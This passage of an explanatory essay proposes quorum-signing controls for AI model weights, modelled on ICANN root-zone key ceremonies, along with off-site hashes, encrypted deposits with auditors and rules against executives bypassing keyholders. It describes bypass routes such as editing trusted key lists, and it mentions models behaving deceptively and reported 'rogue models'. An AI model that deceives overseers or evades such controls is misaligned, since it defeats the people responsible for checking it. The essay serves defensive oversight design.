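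The key stays inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four kinds of role to use one:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the devices and to the material that activates them.
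3. Three of seven Crypto Officers use their own physical keys to open deposit boxes that hold the activation material.

The Crypto Officers come from the wider internet community. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) adds that the ceremonies are also attended by external auditors, occasional guests and staff from Verisign, which maintains the root zone file.

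ICANN also assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest, and puts the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million. The Crypto Officers alone don't achieve that, since the chance that three or more of the seven are dishonest is 0.38%. If a conspiracy also needs a dishonest controller from each pair, the chance falls to about one in 28,000. If the administrator and witness on duty must be dishonest too, it falls to about one in 11 million. But if a corrupt manager could give orders to everyone except the Crypto Officers, the chance would go back up to 0.38%, and most of the protection would then come from those officers, who are outsiders.

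An AI developer could copy several rules from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), which barred anyone from holding more than one trusted role and barred auditors from helping to control the key. An auditor who signs a release will later have to judge their own decision, so the company should give the key to one outside organisation and the audit to another. The IANA document also required the operator to keep one copy of each ceremony's audit log off site and to archive audit data for at least ten years.

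The root zone's arrangement of keys is also a useful model for an AI company. Before each ceremony, Verisign sends in the public keys it will need for the next calendar quarter. The quorum signs them, and Verisign then uses its own key to sign the root zone. An AI company couldn't gather seven people to sign each of the example run's 200 saved states. Its quorum could meet once a quarter to approve the key the training platform uses for routine records, and keep separate release keys for the few times a model goes into service. As with the root zone, nobody who helps control the quorum's key should also control the platform's.

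After a disaster, the root-zone operator may depart from its normal controls if management consents and staff document what they did. An AI company should also require the consent of an outside keyholder, because its managers may be the suspects.

### What to keep outside the company

Earlier checks are of little use to investigators if staff can delete the evidence. An auditor who holds a copy can still examine it, but thieves could then steal it from the auditor as well as from the company. How much they would gain depends on what the company gives the auditor.

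| Lodged with the auditor | Size in the example run | What the auditor can do if staff delete the original | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all saved states | About 6.4 kilobytes | Recognise a changed or invented state | Almost nothing |
| Signed records and logs | Small | Trace inputs, approvals and names | Project details and targets for recruitment |
| Final weights | 140 gigabytes | Test the model for backdoors and compare it with the served one | The model |
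| Full training states and data | 168 terabytes, plus the dataset | Replay any segment | The model, its history and the data |

Every developer should lodge the hashes outside the company, because they cost practically nothing and can't expose the model. The developer needs to send them as soon as the cluster produces them, before anyone has time to alter the files.

Nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash, though, so an executive could still hide what was wrong with a misbehaving model by having staff destroy its checkpoint. For models that do important work, it therefore seems worth depositing the final weights too.

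The company can encrypt the weights before sending them to the auditor and divide the decryption key among its quorum. A thief would then have to break into the auditor's storage and obtain three shares of the key. But an auditor who holds an encrypted file can't tell whether it contains the right model or 140 gigabytes of random numbers. The auditor should check the hash of the weights and then watch the company encrypt them, or have the quorum occasionally decrypt the file on an isolated machine.

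The arrangement must also prevent keyholders from making the copy useless. With a three-of-five rule, the auditor can still recover the weights if two shares are lost, but not if three are. Executives who control three keyholders can therefore read the copy or make it unrecoverable, which is another reason for the limit on appointments. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies of training data in several distant places and checking their hashes regularly. Doing the same with the encrypted weights would protect them against fire or a failed disk.

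### When an executive overrules the quorum

An executive who can't persuade the keyholders may try to replace them, and can do so with one email if the board has left appointments to management. Changing the list of keyholders should therefore require signatures from a quorum of the existing ones, approval from the board committee, and a waiting period of perhaps two weeks. The auditor should be notified when the waiting period starts.

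Someone with an administrator's help can get around the rule more quickly. Each server has a list of trusted public keys, and an administrator who can edit the list can add five new ones. The new keyholders then sign, and the server correctly finds three valid signatures. The list needs the same protection as the weights. For example, the software image that an enclave measures could include the list, and the outside auditor could compare the quote against an approved hash.

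A chief executive who controls the whole company could still have staff set up other servers that don't check signatures. Keys held elsewhere can't prevent that, but they force the executive to involve more people and work outside the approved system. Physical inspections, electricity use and employees' reports may then reveal the extra machines.

An executive will sometimes have a good reason to bypass the rule, such as when three keyholders are ill and a model has to go into service. The servers' emergency override could require approval from the chief executive and one outside keyholder, and apply to one named model. The system should notify the board committee and the auditor before the model starts, because the people who requested the override have little reason to do so themselves.

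### What standards and laws require

The best-known security standard for AI developers is RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights. Each of its five levels describes the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders acting alone, and level 5 (SL5) covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought reaching SL5 would take years of further work and probably help from governments. An employee recruited by a foreign state is therefore a much harder case than the insider at level 3.

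RAND's levels address theft, and Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write a voluntary framework giving developers concrete guidance on tampering. They also propose that teams from US intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure, which would bring in testers whom company executives don't appoint. They warn that many of these controls slow staff down, and that companies will avoid them until the controls are easier to use.

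Developers' policies have mostly followed RAND's emphasis. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights, but left sophisticated insiders outside the scope of that security standard. Requiring two people makes a swap attack harder if the rule covers writing as well as reading, but it doesn't affect someone who writes the training recipe and never touches the finished weights.

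OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tighter security once the company rates a model's risk as "High", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). It also calls for protection against models that behave deceptively during heavy internal use. After the July break-ins, some safety experts thought the company's models might have passed the stricter "Critical" threshold. One told Fortune that if they hadn't, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI both wrote and applies the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is interpreting it fairly or in its own favor.

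The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit can't stop a particular release, and a company may replace its models several times between audits. The auditor will have to judge most of those models from records, so a developer that wants auditors to be able to check its 2027 models should start storing hashes outside the company before it trains them.
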